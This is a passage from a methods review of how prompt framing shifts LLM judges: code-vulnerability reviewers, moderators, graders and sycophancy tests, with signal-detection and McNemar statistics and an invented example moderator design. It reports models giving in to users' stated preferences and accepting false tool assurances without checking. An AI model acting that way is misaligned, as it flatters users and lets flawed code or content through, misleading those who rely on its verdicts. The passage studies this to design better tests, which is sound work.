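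Neither pair is logically equivalent. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge this for the tasks, since confirming that code follows guidelines and searching it for violations are different jobs. They treat the statements about consequences as a gain and a loss version of the same thing, but one mentions the cost of false alarms and the other the cost of missed vulnerabilities. A sensible judge takes both costs into account. Under the assumptions above, its best threshold is

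*c* = (1 / *d′*) × ln[(cost of a false alarm × share harmless) / (cost of a miss × share vulnerable)].

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and half the samples are vulnerable, the best *c* is 0. If false alarms are twice as bad as misses, the best *c* rises to 0.35 for a judge with a *d′* of 2 and to about 3.5 for a judge with a *d′* of 0.2, which then flags almost nothing. A judge that can barely tell vulnerable code from safe code should base its decisions mainly on how bad each error is, so the large shift in LLaMA 3.3 is not in itself irrational. The reviewers may have treated the sentence about delays as an instruction to avoid false alarms. If whoever wrote the prompt didn't intend that, the shift is a misunderstanding that lets vulnerable code through.

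The same formula applies to information about who wrote the code. If a larger share of junior developers' code is vulnerable, the threshold for flagging it should fall. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a reviewer making sensible use of such information would inspect the code more closely, and that its false positives should not increase. That holds only if the inspection shows whether the code is vulnerable. A reviewer that remains unsure should flag more of a junior developer's code, including harmless samples.

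The better evidence of faulty judgement comes from the explanations. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral and junior-developer prompts, but vulnerable when told that a security expert had written them. All nine count as successes when recall is calculated, but GPT-5.2 named the real vulnerability in two of them and got it partly right in two more. In the other five, its explanation was clearly wrong. For example, one function could crash because it never checked for duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory error that did not exist.

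### Reversals that cancel out

When the named author changed from the security engineer to the junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell by only 0.7 points, a net loss of 3 correct verdicts on 435 vulnerable functions. But 27 of its verdicts changed, 15 from "vulnerable" to "safe" and 12 from "safe" to "vulnerable". GPT-5.2 changed about as many verdicts, but 23 went from "vulnerable" to "safe" and only 5 went the other way, so its recall fell by 4.4 points.

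A frame can therefore change individual verdicts even when its net effect is small. If a company rejects code based on one review, the gross figure shows how many decisions depended on the author's description. However, some of Claude's 27 changes may be due to chance, because the temperature was 0.2, and only repeated runs of the same prompt would show how many to expect. The comparison also misses any effect that both descriptions share. Claude found 73 per cent of vulnerabilities when the prompt named no author and more than 82 per cent with either author. Its false positive rate also rose, from 63 per cent with no author to 80 per cent with the expert.

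### Trust in a static-analysis report

For *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) wrote a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. It lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one and any missing checks. They gave its notes to models reviewing vulnerable and fixed functions. In some conditions the notes were false. A false assurance listed a check that a vulnerable function lacked, and a false alarm listed as missing a check that a fixed function contained. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

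If notes only moved the threshold, assurances would make models flag less and alarms would make them flag more. In seven models that Liu and Gao tested after fixing their hypothesis, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 points, but false alarms also moved verdicts away from "vulnerable", by 6 points. The models' answers suggest that this happened because they typically responded to an alarm by examining the operation, finding the check and clearing the function, but often repeated an assurance without looking further. DeepSeek-chat, one of four models in an earlier round, disputed at least 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances, by an automatic count that tends to miss some disputes. Its recall fell from 75 to 64 per cent under false assurances, while the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared rose from 67 to 79 per cent under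 false alarms. The content of a note can therefore affect what a model examines, as well as how much suspicion it requires before flagging a function.

Trust in the tool does not explain why DeepSeek-chat treated assurances and alarms differently. The prompt described the tool's analysis as exact for the function's own code, so a reviewer who believed this could reasonably accept an assurance. But the same description covered the alarms, and DeepSeek-chat disputed most of them.

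The prompt also contained the code that contradicted the notes. When a separate request asked DeepSeek-chat to check each claim, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms, while rejecting only 2 per cent of the true statements that a check was present. It could usually have found the error, and a reviewer asked to audit code should look for it. The model handled alarms less well than its verdicts suggest, because it also rejected 45 per cent of the true statements that a check was missing. Some of its success with false alarms may have come from general scepticism, which was always correct in a condition where every alarm was false.

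Checking claims separately and showing the reviewer which ones had failed raised DeepSeek-chat's recall under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent on new functions. It caused no loss when the assurances were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78 to 84 per cent, which could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify had initially raised DeepSeek-chat's recall from 64 to 82 per cent, but on a second set of functions it raised recall only from 38 to 45 per cent.

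### Judges that can tell the difference

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested judges with much better discrimination than the code reviewers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the prompt always included a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its recommendation.

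When customer reviews did not name the restaurant, a detailed account of the checking lowered the judges' accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. They still caught almost every bad recommendation, but their false positive rate rose from 39 to 60 per cent. *d′* rose from 2.4 to 2.7, and *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The values of *d′* are uncertain because there were so few misses. When recall reaches 100 per cent, *z* is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate slightly to get a finite number. This adjustment does not affect the change in false positives. Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced false positives in every model, but in three of the five they still rose as the account became more detailed.

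Such a shift can be worthwhile if misses are harmful enough. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed account would prevent 7 misses and add 105 false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that the shift would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Toxicity, diagnosis and grading

A moderator's accuracy can stay almost constant while the amount of harmful content it lets through changes greatly. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen 2.5 32B judged the same content, half of it harmful. Their average rates give both models a *d′* of about 2.3.

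| Model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 25% | 6% | +0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86% | 9% | 19% | −0.23 |

If a new prompt moved a moderator from the first row to the second, its score on a balanced test would rise by less than two points. But in a queue of 10,000 posts with 200 harmful ones, the moderator would catch about 32 more harmful posts and wrongly flag about 1,260 more harmless ones. Hwang and colleagues found contradictions between "toxic" and "non-toxic", but without error rates for each wording, these contradictions cannot show whether such a shift occurred.

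A prompt can raise recall without improving diagnosis, as a small experiment on eye images shows. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, asked a model with one billion parameters to choose whether photographs of the retina showed haemorrhage (bleeding) or drusen (yellow deposits). Adding a textbook description of haemorrhage raised the share of haemorrhages it recognised from 34 to 36 per cent, but also raised the share of drusen it misdiagnosed as haemorrhage from 18 to 28 per cent. With 50 images in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether the model's ability to tell the two conditions apart changed as well.

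Medical models can also decline to answer, which *d′* and *c* do not capture. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), Gemma's accuracy on chest X-rays was 56 per cent under one prompt and 15 per cent when the question was "Pneumonia present?". But it refused to answer that question in 84 per cent of cases, so nearly all the answers it gave were correct.

A change of threshold can improve grading results. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models look for errors in solutions to maths problems. In some conversations, the model had already checked and repaired a different solution. This made all three models more lenient under each of five wordings, with no detectable change in *d′*. The study could have missed a modest change, because the margin of error for *d′* was twice that for *c*.

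The earlier exchange reduced the share of correct solutions in which Ministral 3 14B wrongly reported errors from 69 to 63 per cent, while the share of faulty solutions it caught fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. Its *d′* barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, but the average of its accuracies on correct and faulty solutions rose from 64 to 67 per cent because its original threshold for reporting an error had been too low. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of the original false alarms by hand and judged 41 of them plainly wrong. Most of the rest were defensible under a stricter reading.

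Other changes to the prompt did reduce discrimination. When the prompt stated that the grader or another model would repair the solution later, *d′* fell in all 13 comparisons where the two Qwen models showed a clear change.

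## Designing a test that isolates the frame

Changing the frame of a prompt often changes something else too, such as its length, the answers it mentions or the task it sets. If the model's verdict then changes, a researcher can easily mistake the effect of that other change for a framing effect.

### Keeping the rest of the prompt the same

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, measures how often a model gives in when a user objects. Its results suggested that objections work better before the model has answered than afterwards. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out another difference between the two kinds of prompt. In the weakest objection after an answer, the user only said they thought the model was wrong, whereas a prompt before an answer had to name an alternative because there was nothing yet to object to.

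Gupta and colleagues therefore added the missing condition, an objection that comes after the answer and names an alternative. The table shows how naming an answer and objecting early each changed the share of responses that adopted the user's answer. These two changes add up to the difference that the original design would show.

| Model and task | Naming an answer, points | Objecting early, points | Original comparison, points |
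|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 | +31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 | +15.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 | +34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 | +20.8 |

In the original comparison, early objections have more effect than late ones in all five rows. In the corrected comparison, where both objections name an answer, early objections have less effect in three rows, and the 5.7-point difference in the last row could be chance. The corrected comparison still does not isolate timing completely. In the multiple-choice version, the early prompt presupposes that the suggested answer is right by asking *why* it is, while the late prompt presents it as an opinion ("I think the answer is").

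The position of an instruction can also affect the result. Benchmarks usually tell the model to reply in a fixed format so that software can score the answer. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen 2.5 3B gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and Qwen3 4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Benchmarks that put the instruction in different places could therefore rank these models differently.

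The item must also stay the same, down to words that seem harmless. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 per cent of non-toxic news comments that did not contain the word "you", but 51 per cent of those that used second-person words four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent respectively. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do, so if a researcher tested one frame on replies and another on opening comments, the frame used for the replies would seem to make the model more suspicious.

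The test also needs to hold constant the policy that the model applies. In *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides and Pallis, 2026), supplying definitions changed up to 28 per cent of hate-speech verdicts without consistently improving them. If only one of two prompts includes a definition, the comparison may measure the effect of the definition instead of the frame.

### Choosing which frames to compare

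Two frames that seem to test the same thing can give very different results. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations in which a model had given a moral verdict and a user then pushed back, either by saying that the opposite verdict was right or by challenging the model's verdict without proposing another. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the challenge by 21.7, so which of the two models looks more sycophantic depends on the kind of pushback. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated (an average rank correlation of −0.01).

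A frame can also combine several cues. "The correct answer is B. Check the question independently before answering" contains the name of an option, a claim that it is correct and a request to check. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) separates the effects of the claim and the request with a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. After each correct answer, an English follow-up presented a wrong option either as a candidate or as the correct answer, with or without a request to verify. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong option.

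| | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Option named as a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Option stated to be correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

The effect of asserting that the option is correct is the difference between the rows. Without a request to verify it is 74.7 − 54.1 = 20.6 points, and with one it is 67.0 − 26.8 = 40.2. The average of the two is the main effect of assertion:

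(20.6 + 40.2) / 2 = 30.4 points.

The effect of the request to verify is the difference between the columns, which is −27.3 points for a candidate and −7.7 for an asserted answer. Its main effect is

(−27.3 − 7.7) / 2 = −17.5 points.

The interaction measures how far the effect of one cue depends on the other:

40.2 − 20.6 = 19.6 points.

Awuni and colleagues report −17.4 and 19.7 for the last two, because they worked from unrounded figures. The request to verify halved the influence of a mere candidate but had little effect on that of a confident assertion.

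Suppose a researcher had tested only two of the four prompts. Comparing "candidate, please verify" with "correct answer" gives a difference of 47.9 points, while comparing "candidate" with "correct answer, please verify" gives 12.9. Each figure mixes the effect of assertion with the effect of the request to verify, so the researcher could mistake either one for the effect of assertion alone.

Some of the 30.4 points do not represent mistakes in reasoning. The models initially answered only 1,415 of 4,200 questions correctly (34 per cent), while guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. If they guessed evenly whenever they did not know, about two-thirds of those correct answers were lucky. It is reasonable for a model to accept a confident correction when it is guessing. Awuni and colleagues partly addressed this by reordering the options and asking again. On the 611 answers that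 were still correct, the effect of assertion was 34.8 points, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole effect. In a related test, stating that an option was correct moved the models towards true answers about as much as towards false ones.

### What counts as neutral

An effect is a difference, so it depends on the condition that the researcher subtracts. Before the factorial test, Awuni and colleagues ran an experiment with follow-ups in the African languages themselves. When the follow-ups presented the wrong option as correct, the models chose it at least once in three turns in 67.8 per cent of cases. There were three possible baselines:

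| Baseline | Chose the wrong option | Apparent effect of endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question without naming an option | 14.5% | 53.3 points |
| Name the option but tell the model not to rely on it | 27.6% | 40.2 points |
| Say that an earlier answer suggested it, and ask the model to verify | 38.6% | 29.2 points |

All three comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different effects. The 53.3-point difference includes the effect of mentioning the option at all. The 29.2-point difference excludes most of that effect, but it compares an endorsement with a weaker suggestion and a request to verify. "A user's endorsement changes the answer by 53 points" would therefore mislead readers who took it to mean the effect of confidence alone.

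When the frame is a single added sentence, the natural control is the same prompt without that sentence. Huang and Zhang used this control and found that models sometimes changed their answers without any pushback. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26 per cent of the time. Without the control, all of those changes would have counted as giving in to the user.

Results in the deleted-sentence control can shift when another part of the design changes. In one experiment, Huang and Zhang inserted an earlier answer that the model rarely gave, either alone or with written reasons. With the reasons, the model kept the inserted answer more often when nobody challenged it, but it changed its answer under pressure about as often as before. The measured effect of pressure therefore grew because of the shift in the control.

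Scores that express change as a percentage of the baseline are even more sensitive. In the Polish part of Braun's experiment, replacing two named options with a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to the second option by 536 per cent in Gemma and 27 per cent in Mistral. These figures differ so much largely because Gemma had chosen the second named option only 144 times out of 3,453, while Mistral had chosen it 1,870 times. In percentage points, the increases were much closer, at 22 for Gemma and 15 for Mistral.

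### The tag-question study

The wording of even a plain question can determine whether a model seems to resist users or agree with them. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Tapan Parikh tested this on 106 models with 20 personal decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as what to name a cat, and half had larger consequences, such as which job offer to take. Each decision had two defensible options, so there was no correct answer for a tag to reveal.

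Parikh asked about each option in three wordings. One mentioned only that option ("Is Luna the better choice?"), one listed both options first, and one asked whether to go with the option ("Should I go with Luna?"). Parikh used each wording as a plain question, with the confident tag "right?", and with the tentative tag "maybe?". The models could reply only "yes" or "no", and Parikh sampled each prompt four times. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers.

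| Wording | Plain question | "right?" | "maybe?" | Tag effect ("right?" minus plain), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option mentioned | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7.1 |
| Both options mentioned | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1.4 |
| Should I go with it? | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17.0 |

"Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of 106 models when the prompt mentioned one option, 102 of 103 when it mentioned both, and 103 of 106 when the question was whether to go with the option. Part of the gap may come from a difference in meaning, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model could say yes to that for both names. That reading is less plausible for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where the gap was smaller but still averaged 20.6 points.

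The tag effect is much less stable. A researcher would conclude from the middle row that "right?" makes almost no difference on average, and from the last row that models strongly resist it. This gap comes mainly from the plain questions, since answers to the tagged questions hardly differ between the two wordings. When the plain question listed both options, models often said "no" to each, apparently because they declined to rank them. When it asked whether to go with an option, they could say "yes" to both.

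Agreement after "right?" followed these changes only part of the way. Within a model, a wording that raised the share of "yes" to the plain question by 10 points raised it after "right?" by about 6. If *n* is the percentage of "yes" to the plain question, a line that roughly fits the averages in the table is

"yes" after "right?" = 12 + 0.6*n*,

so that

tag effect = 12 + 0.6*n* − *n* = 12 − 0.4*n*.

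The effect is zero when *n* is 30, about −7 when it is 48 and about −16 when it is 71. A score that subtracts a neutral condition therefore depends on the level of that condition. The wording of the plain question sets the zero point, which determines whether a typical model seems to agree or resist.

A very low or very high rate of agreement with the plain question can also hide the tag's effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" to 59 per cent of the "Should I go with it?" questions and to 8 per cent with the tag "right?", a drop of 51 points. When the prompt listed both options, it said "yes" to only 2 per cent of the plain questions. The tag could then lower agreement by at most 2 points, so this result does not show that the tag had stopped affecting Haiku. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 91 per cent of the plain questions when the prompt mentioned one option, which left little room for an increase.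 When the prompt mentioned both, the tag raised its agreement from 56 to 85 per cent. Parikh made no claims about the direction of the effect for models that said "yes" to fewer than 10 per cent of the plain questions.

Newer models resisted "right?" more than older ones when the prompt mentioned one option. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six families Parikh compared moved in this direction, though not steadily, and DeepSeek's models did not. When the prompt mentioned both options, the trend was weaker and depended largely on the GPT family and on models that rarely answered "yes". Release order did not predict the effect of "Should I go with it?", because older models resisted it too. The results therefore do not show that newer models resist leading questions more in general.

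Comparisons that leave out the plain question avoid this dependence. For example, a test can change only "maybe?" to "right?" in the same sentence. SWAY similarly compares opposite opinions. Comparing models under the same wording is also safer than interpreting the sign of one model's score.

### A stated preference without a tag

Newer models may resist "right?" because they notice when a user wants confirmation and become more careful. To test this, Parikh replaced the tag with a statement of the user's preference: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by 24 points on average compared with the plain question, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after the stated preference.

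A model that resisted pressure from the user's preference should have resisted in both cases. The models may have been less likely to contradict a decision the user had already made, so Parikh also tried "I'm leaning toward Luna" on the first 45 models. Of the 17 that resisted the "right?" tag, 15 agreed with this wording at least as often as with the plain question. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" produced much the same pattern across models as the original tag.

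The resistance therefore seems to depend on the form of the request. A researcher who tested only tags would conclude that these models had become less sycophantic, although they still moved towards a preference stated another way. Parikh cautions that the experiment cannot distinguish a learned reaction to tags from a judgement that happens to coincide with them. A "no" can also be a refusal to choose. In a check of longer replies, a human coder classified 24 of the 47 replies beginning with "no" as refusals or as "it depends".

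Four sets of open models, with versions saved at different stages of training, suggest that the pattern comes from post-training. None reliably agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?" before post-training, but all did afterwards. None resisted "right?" at any stage, so whatever causes the resistance in newer closed models seems to be absent from these open training methods.

### Reversing the question, the options and the labels

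Counterbalancing means running each comparison in both directions so that fixed preferences cancel out. Parikh asked about both options of every decision for this reason. If a model already answers "yes" to getting a dog 95 per cent of the time, a tag can hardly raise that rate, but it might raise a 10 per cent rate for getting a cat. A test that asked only about dogs would suggest that the tag had no effect.

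Reversing the question also helps separate a change in the verdict from a change in the choice of word. Suppose a note saying "This comment is harmless" makes a moderator 10 percentage points more likely to say "no", whatever the question. The moderator will seem to follow the note when asked "Is the comment toxic?", because "no" means harmless, and to go against it by the same amount when asked "Is the comment non-toxic?" The two effects average to zero, which is correct because the note changed the choice of word and not the verdict.

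Huang and Zhang found that pushback often caused such a shift towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaging over both questions removes the shift only if both answers can move by the full amount. If a comment is so plainly toxic that the moderator never says "yes" to "Is it non-toxic?", a 10-point push towards "no" cannot lower that rate any further. It still lowers the "yes" answers to "Is it toxic?" from 100 to 90 per cent, so the average falsely indicates 5 points of deference.

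A label swap replaces "yes" and "no" with letters and reverses what the letters mean in half of the prompts. When Parikh did this for 102 models, agreement still fell after "right?" in 48 of the 49 models where it had clearly fallen before, so this resistance did not depend on the word "no". But much of the apparent agreement in older or smaller models disappeared. The tag effect dropped from +32 to +4 points in MythoMax, from +24 to +6 in Phi-4 and from +16 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 72B. These models had mostly been saying the word "yes" more often after a tag.

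Reversing the order in which "yes" and "no" are printed separates the effect of the words from the effect of their position. Huang used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose bias was −0.91 with "yes" first. The published components imply a bias of −0.49 with "no" first. Half the sum of these two figures (−0.70) is the effect of the words, and half the difference (−0.21) is the effect of their position. With only the original order, the whole −0.91 would have looked like an effect of the words.

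Researchers can also avoid fixed answers. Huang let models state their decisions freely and had two other models classify each response. The classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of responses and agreed on the classification 99.3 per cent of the time. This method removes the influence of printed labels, but the judge models have to interpret the answers, and their prompts need the same checks.

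The order of the conditions matters if the respondent remembers earlier ones. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, 198 students answered the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios later, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference between their answers. Half the students should have started with the losses. With a language model, each prompt can be given in a new conversation so that earlier prompts don't affect the answer.

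### How many wordings represent a frame

A frame, such as asserting that an answer is correct, can be worded in many ways. If a researcher tests only one wording of each frame, they cannot separate the effect of the frame from that of the wording. For example, two ways of asking whether a comment is toxic might lead a model to flag 30 and 40 per cent of comments as toxic, and two ways of asking whether it is non-toxic might lead it to flag 35 and 45 per cent. On average, the model flags 5 percentage points more comments when asked the non-toxic question. But a researcher who used one wording of each question could find a difference of −5, +5 or +15 points, depending on the wordings they chose.

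Awuni and colleagues expressed assertion in three ways:

| Option named as a candidate | Option stated to be correct | Effect of assertion |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: …" | "Correct answer: …" | 42.5 points |
| "A possible answer is …" | "The correct answer is …" | 28.5 points |
| "Consider … as the candidate answer" | "Treat … as the correct answer" | 20.1 points |

The effects all go in the same direction, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. The average of 30.4 points has a margin of error of about 2 points, which covers variation between questions but not between wordings. The last pair also differs from the others because "treat" is an instruction. A single paraphrase can change the result even more. In Twi, Qwen3 8B chose the wrong option in 34 of 48 cases after one endorsement and in only 2 after a paraphrase of it. If the researchers had tested only one of these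 wordings, they would have called the model either very easily swayed or almost immune, depending on which they used.

Evaluation prompts have the same weakness. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of each prompt for tasks such as rating dialogue or checking answers. They measured agreement between the verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated the same prompt, but averaged between 0.34 and 0.47, depending on the model, when they changed the wording. Human annotators who received the same rewordings reached 0.80.

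Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because not all the rewordings meant the same thing. The criterion was "understandable" in one prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another, which is a higher standard. People who compared the prompts rated them 76 out of 100, on average, for being the same task. Random sampling may also have caused disagreement. Agreement between identical prompts was 0.89 at a temperature close to zero, but only 0.39 at 0.7. At the higher temperature, a researcher who had not repeated the prompts could have blamed the wording for changes caused by sampling.

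A good set of wordings varies the language without adding a new cue. For this reason, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues separate synonyms, antonyms and agreement-seeking phrases in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. Replacing "toxic" with "abusive" may preserve the question's meaning if the policy treats the two words alike, but adding "right?" suggests that the model should agree.

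No fixed number of wordings is enough. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with a single consistent answer kept falling as the number of paraphrases rose to five. Like strict accuracy in FramingQA, this share means little without the number of wordings. An average over wordings does not fall just because there are more of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting that average alongside the share of items a model gets right under every wording.

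### A test for a content moderator

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether comments are toxic, and wants to know whether a note in the prompt can sway it. The note states a verdict but does not say who believes it, so this tests suggestion, not sycophancy. The company takes 400 comments, half of which human raters consider toxic, and includes clear and borderline cases in both halves. The borderline cases matter because Huang and Zhang found effects about 40 points larger on items where a model was undecided than on items where it always gave the same answer.

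Every prompt contains the same comment text, policy and definition of "toxic", with the answer instruction in the same place. Under the policy, each comment is either toxic or non-toxic. The company also explains in the prompt that a program assigns notes at random, so a note gives no information about the comment. The company uses one model version with one set of settings and starts a new conversation for each prompt.

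| Condition | Versions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No note | The note is missing | Baseline for the effect of adding a note |
| Irrelevant note | "This comment is next in line." | Shows the effect of adding any sentence of similar length |
| Toxic note | "This comment is toxic." | Suggests that the model should flag the comment |
| Non-toxic note | "This comment is non-toxic." | Suggests the opposite, for the main comparison with the toxic note |
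| Direction of the question | "Is this comment toxic?" and "Is this comment non-toxic?" | Cancels a fixed preference for "yes" or "no", and shows how often the model contradicts itself without a note |
| Answer order | "Yes or No" and "No or Yes" | Cancels a preference for the option printed first |
| Answer labels | A for yes and B for no, then the reverse | Shows whether the result depends on the words "yes" and "no" |
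| Wording | Five versions of each question and note | Shows how much the result varies with the wording |
| Repetition | All prompts without a note, run a second time | Shows how many verdicts change by chance |

The company uses every combination of the four note conditions, two questions, four answer formats (words in two orders and letters with two meanings) and five wordings. That makes 160 prompts for each comment, or 64,000 in total, and the repetition adds 16,000. A smaller version could assign one wording to each comment at random, as long as all the conditions for that comment use it.

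The next table shows invented results for the harmless comments when the answer options are "yes" and "no". Each figure is the share of comments the model flags, averaged over wordings and answer orders.

| Note | "Is this comment toxic?" | "Is this comment non-toxic?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28% |
| Irrelevant | 22% | 30% |
| Toxic | 34% | 38% |
| Non-toxic | 14% | 26% |

Changing the note from non-toxic to toxic raises flags by 20 points when the question is "Is this comment toxic?" and by 12 under the other question, an average of 16. Each effect is 4 points from the average because the toxic note also pushes the model towards the word "yes", which means "flag" only under the first question. If that explanation is right, both effects should be 16 points when letter labels replace "yes" and "no".

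If the company asked only "Is this comment toxic?" and compared the toxic note with no note, it would find that the note adds 14 points. Averaging over both questions lowers this to 12, and comparing the toxic note with the irrelevant note instead of no note lowers it to 10. The wording of the question is also a frame that affects the model. Even without a note, the model flags 8 points more of the harmless comments when asked whether they are non-toxic than when asked whether they are toxic.

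Because the prompt says that the notes are random, any systematic movement towards them is an error. In practice a note might come from a trained reviewer and deserve some weight. The company could measure how much weight the model gives such notes by replacing the statement about randomness with the reviewer's accuracy and varying the stated figure, as in the earlier ten-option test.

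## Scoring the results and comparing them across domains

Suppose the content moderator in the last example judges 200 comments twice, once with the irrelevant note and once with the toxic one. The table sorts the comments by their two verdicts.

| | Flagged with toxic note | Not flagged with toxic note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with irrelevant note | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Not flagged with irrelevant note | 30 | 110 | 140 |
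| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

### Net shift, gross flips and McNemar's test

The toxic note raises the number of flagged comments from 60 to 80, a net shift of 10 percentage points. But 40 verdicts changed, 30 towards "toxic" and 10 away from it, so the gross flip rate is 20 per cent. A company needs the net shift to know how many more comments it will remove, and the gross rate to know how many decisions depended on the note.

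McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction by more than chance would explain. It uses only the 40 comments whose verdict changed. If the note had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is

2 × [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flips out of 40. A test that treated the verdicts as coming from two separate groups of 200 comments would give about 0.04, because it ignores the fact that each comment appears in both. *Context Over Content* (2026) uses McNemar's test in this way for safety verdicts, with each item as its own control.

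The next table shows how the three scores can diverge.

| Items | Flips towards "toxic" | Flips away | Net shift | Gross flip rate | McNemar's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 10 | 10 points | 20% | 0.002 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 10 points | 10% | 0.000002 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 points | 20% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 10 | 1 point | 2% | 0.002 |

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift, and the gross rate counts all flips regardless of direction. The *p*-value does not measure the size of the effect, since adding 1,800 comments with unchanged verdicts would not change it. The confidence interval for the net shift, about 4 to 16 points here, is more useful. None of these scores shows whether the new verdicts are better. Judging that requires separate counts for toxic and harmless comments.

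When Shahriar and colleagues changed the named author of the code, 15 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flips went one way and 12 the other (*p* = 0.70), while GPT-5.2's split 23 to 5 (*p* = 0.0009). Net and gross figures are almost equal when nearly all flips go the same way. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), for example, moving from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, and at least 99 per cent of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

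### The noise floor

Some of the moderator's 40 flips might have happened even if the note had stayed the same. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that differ when the same prompt is run twice. If it is 6 per cent under both notes, repetition alone would produce about 12 flips in 200 comments, leaving an excess of about 28 flips, or 14 percentage points. Random flips are equally likely to go either way, so they make the net shift less certain but do not bias it.

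Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. Between two runs of the Arena-Hard test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 5.2 per cent. A likely cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that providers process many requests together, so small rounding differences can change the verdict when two answers are nearly tied. Gemini's changes came from about one item in eight, and on those items two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time. A noise floor measured on easy items would therefore be too low for a test with many borderline ones.

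Lowering the temperature helps some judges more than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. A temperature of zero can also hide an effect. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives in to a user in 20 per cent of samples is still most likely to keep its answer, so a single run at zero would show no sycophancy. They sampled each prompt 20 times instead.

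Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, accounted for judges' inconsistency when the wording stays the same. They had 25 judges answer each question twice in each of two wordings, then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries, 5.7 when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the response people preferred and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage.

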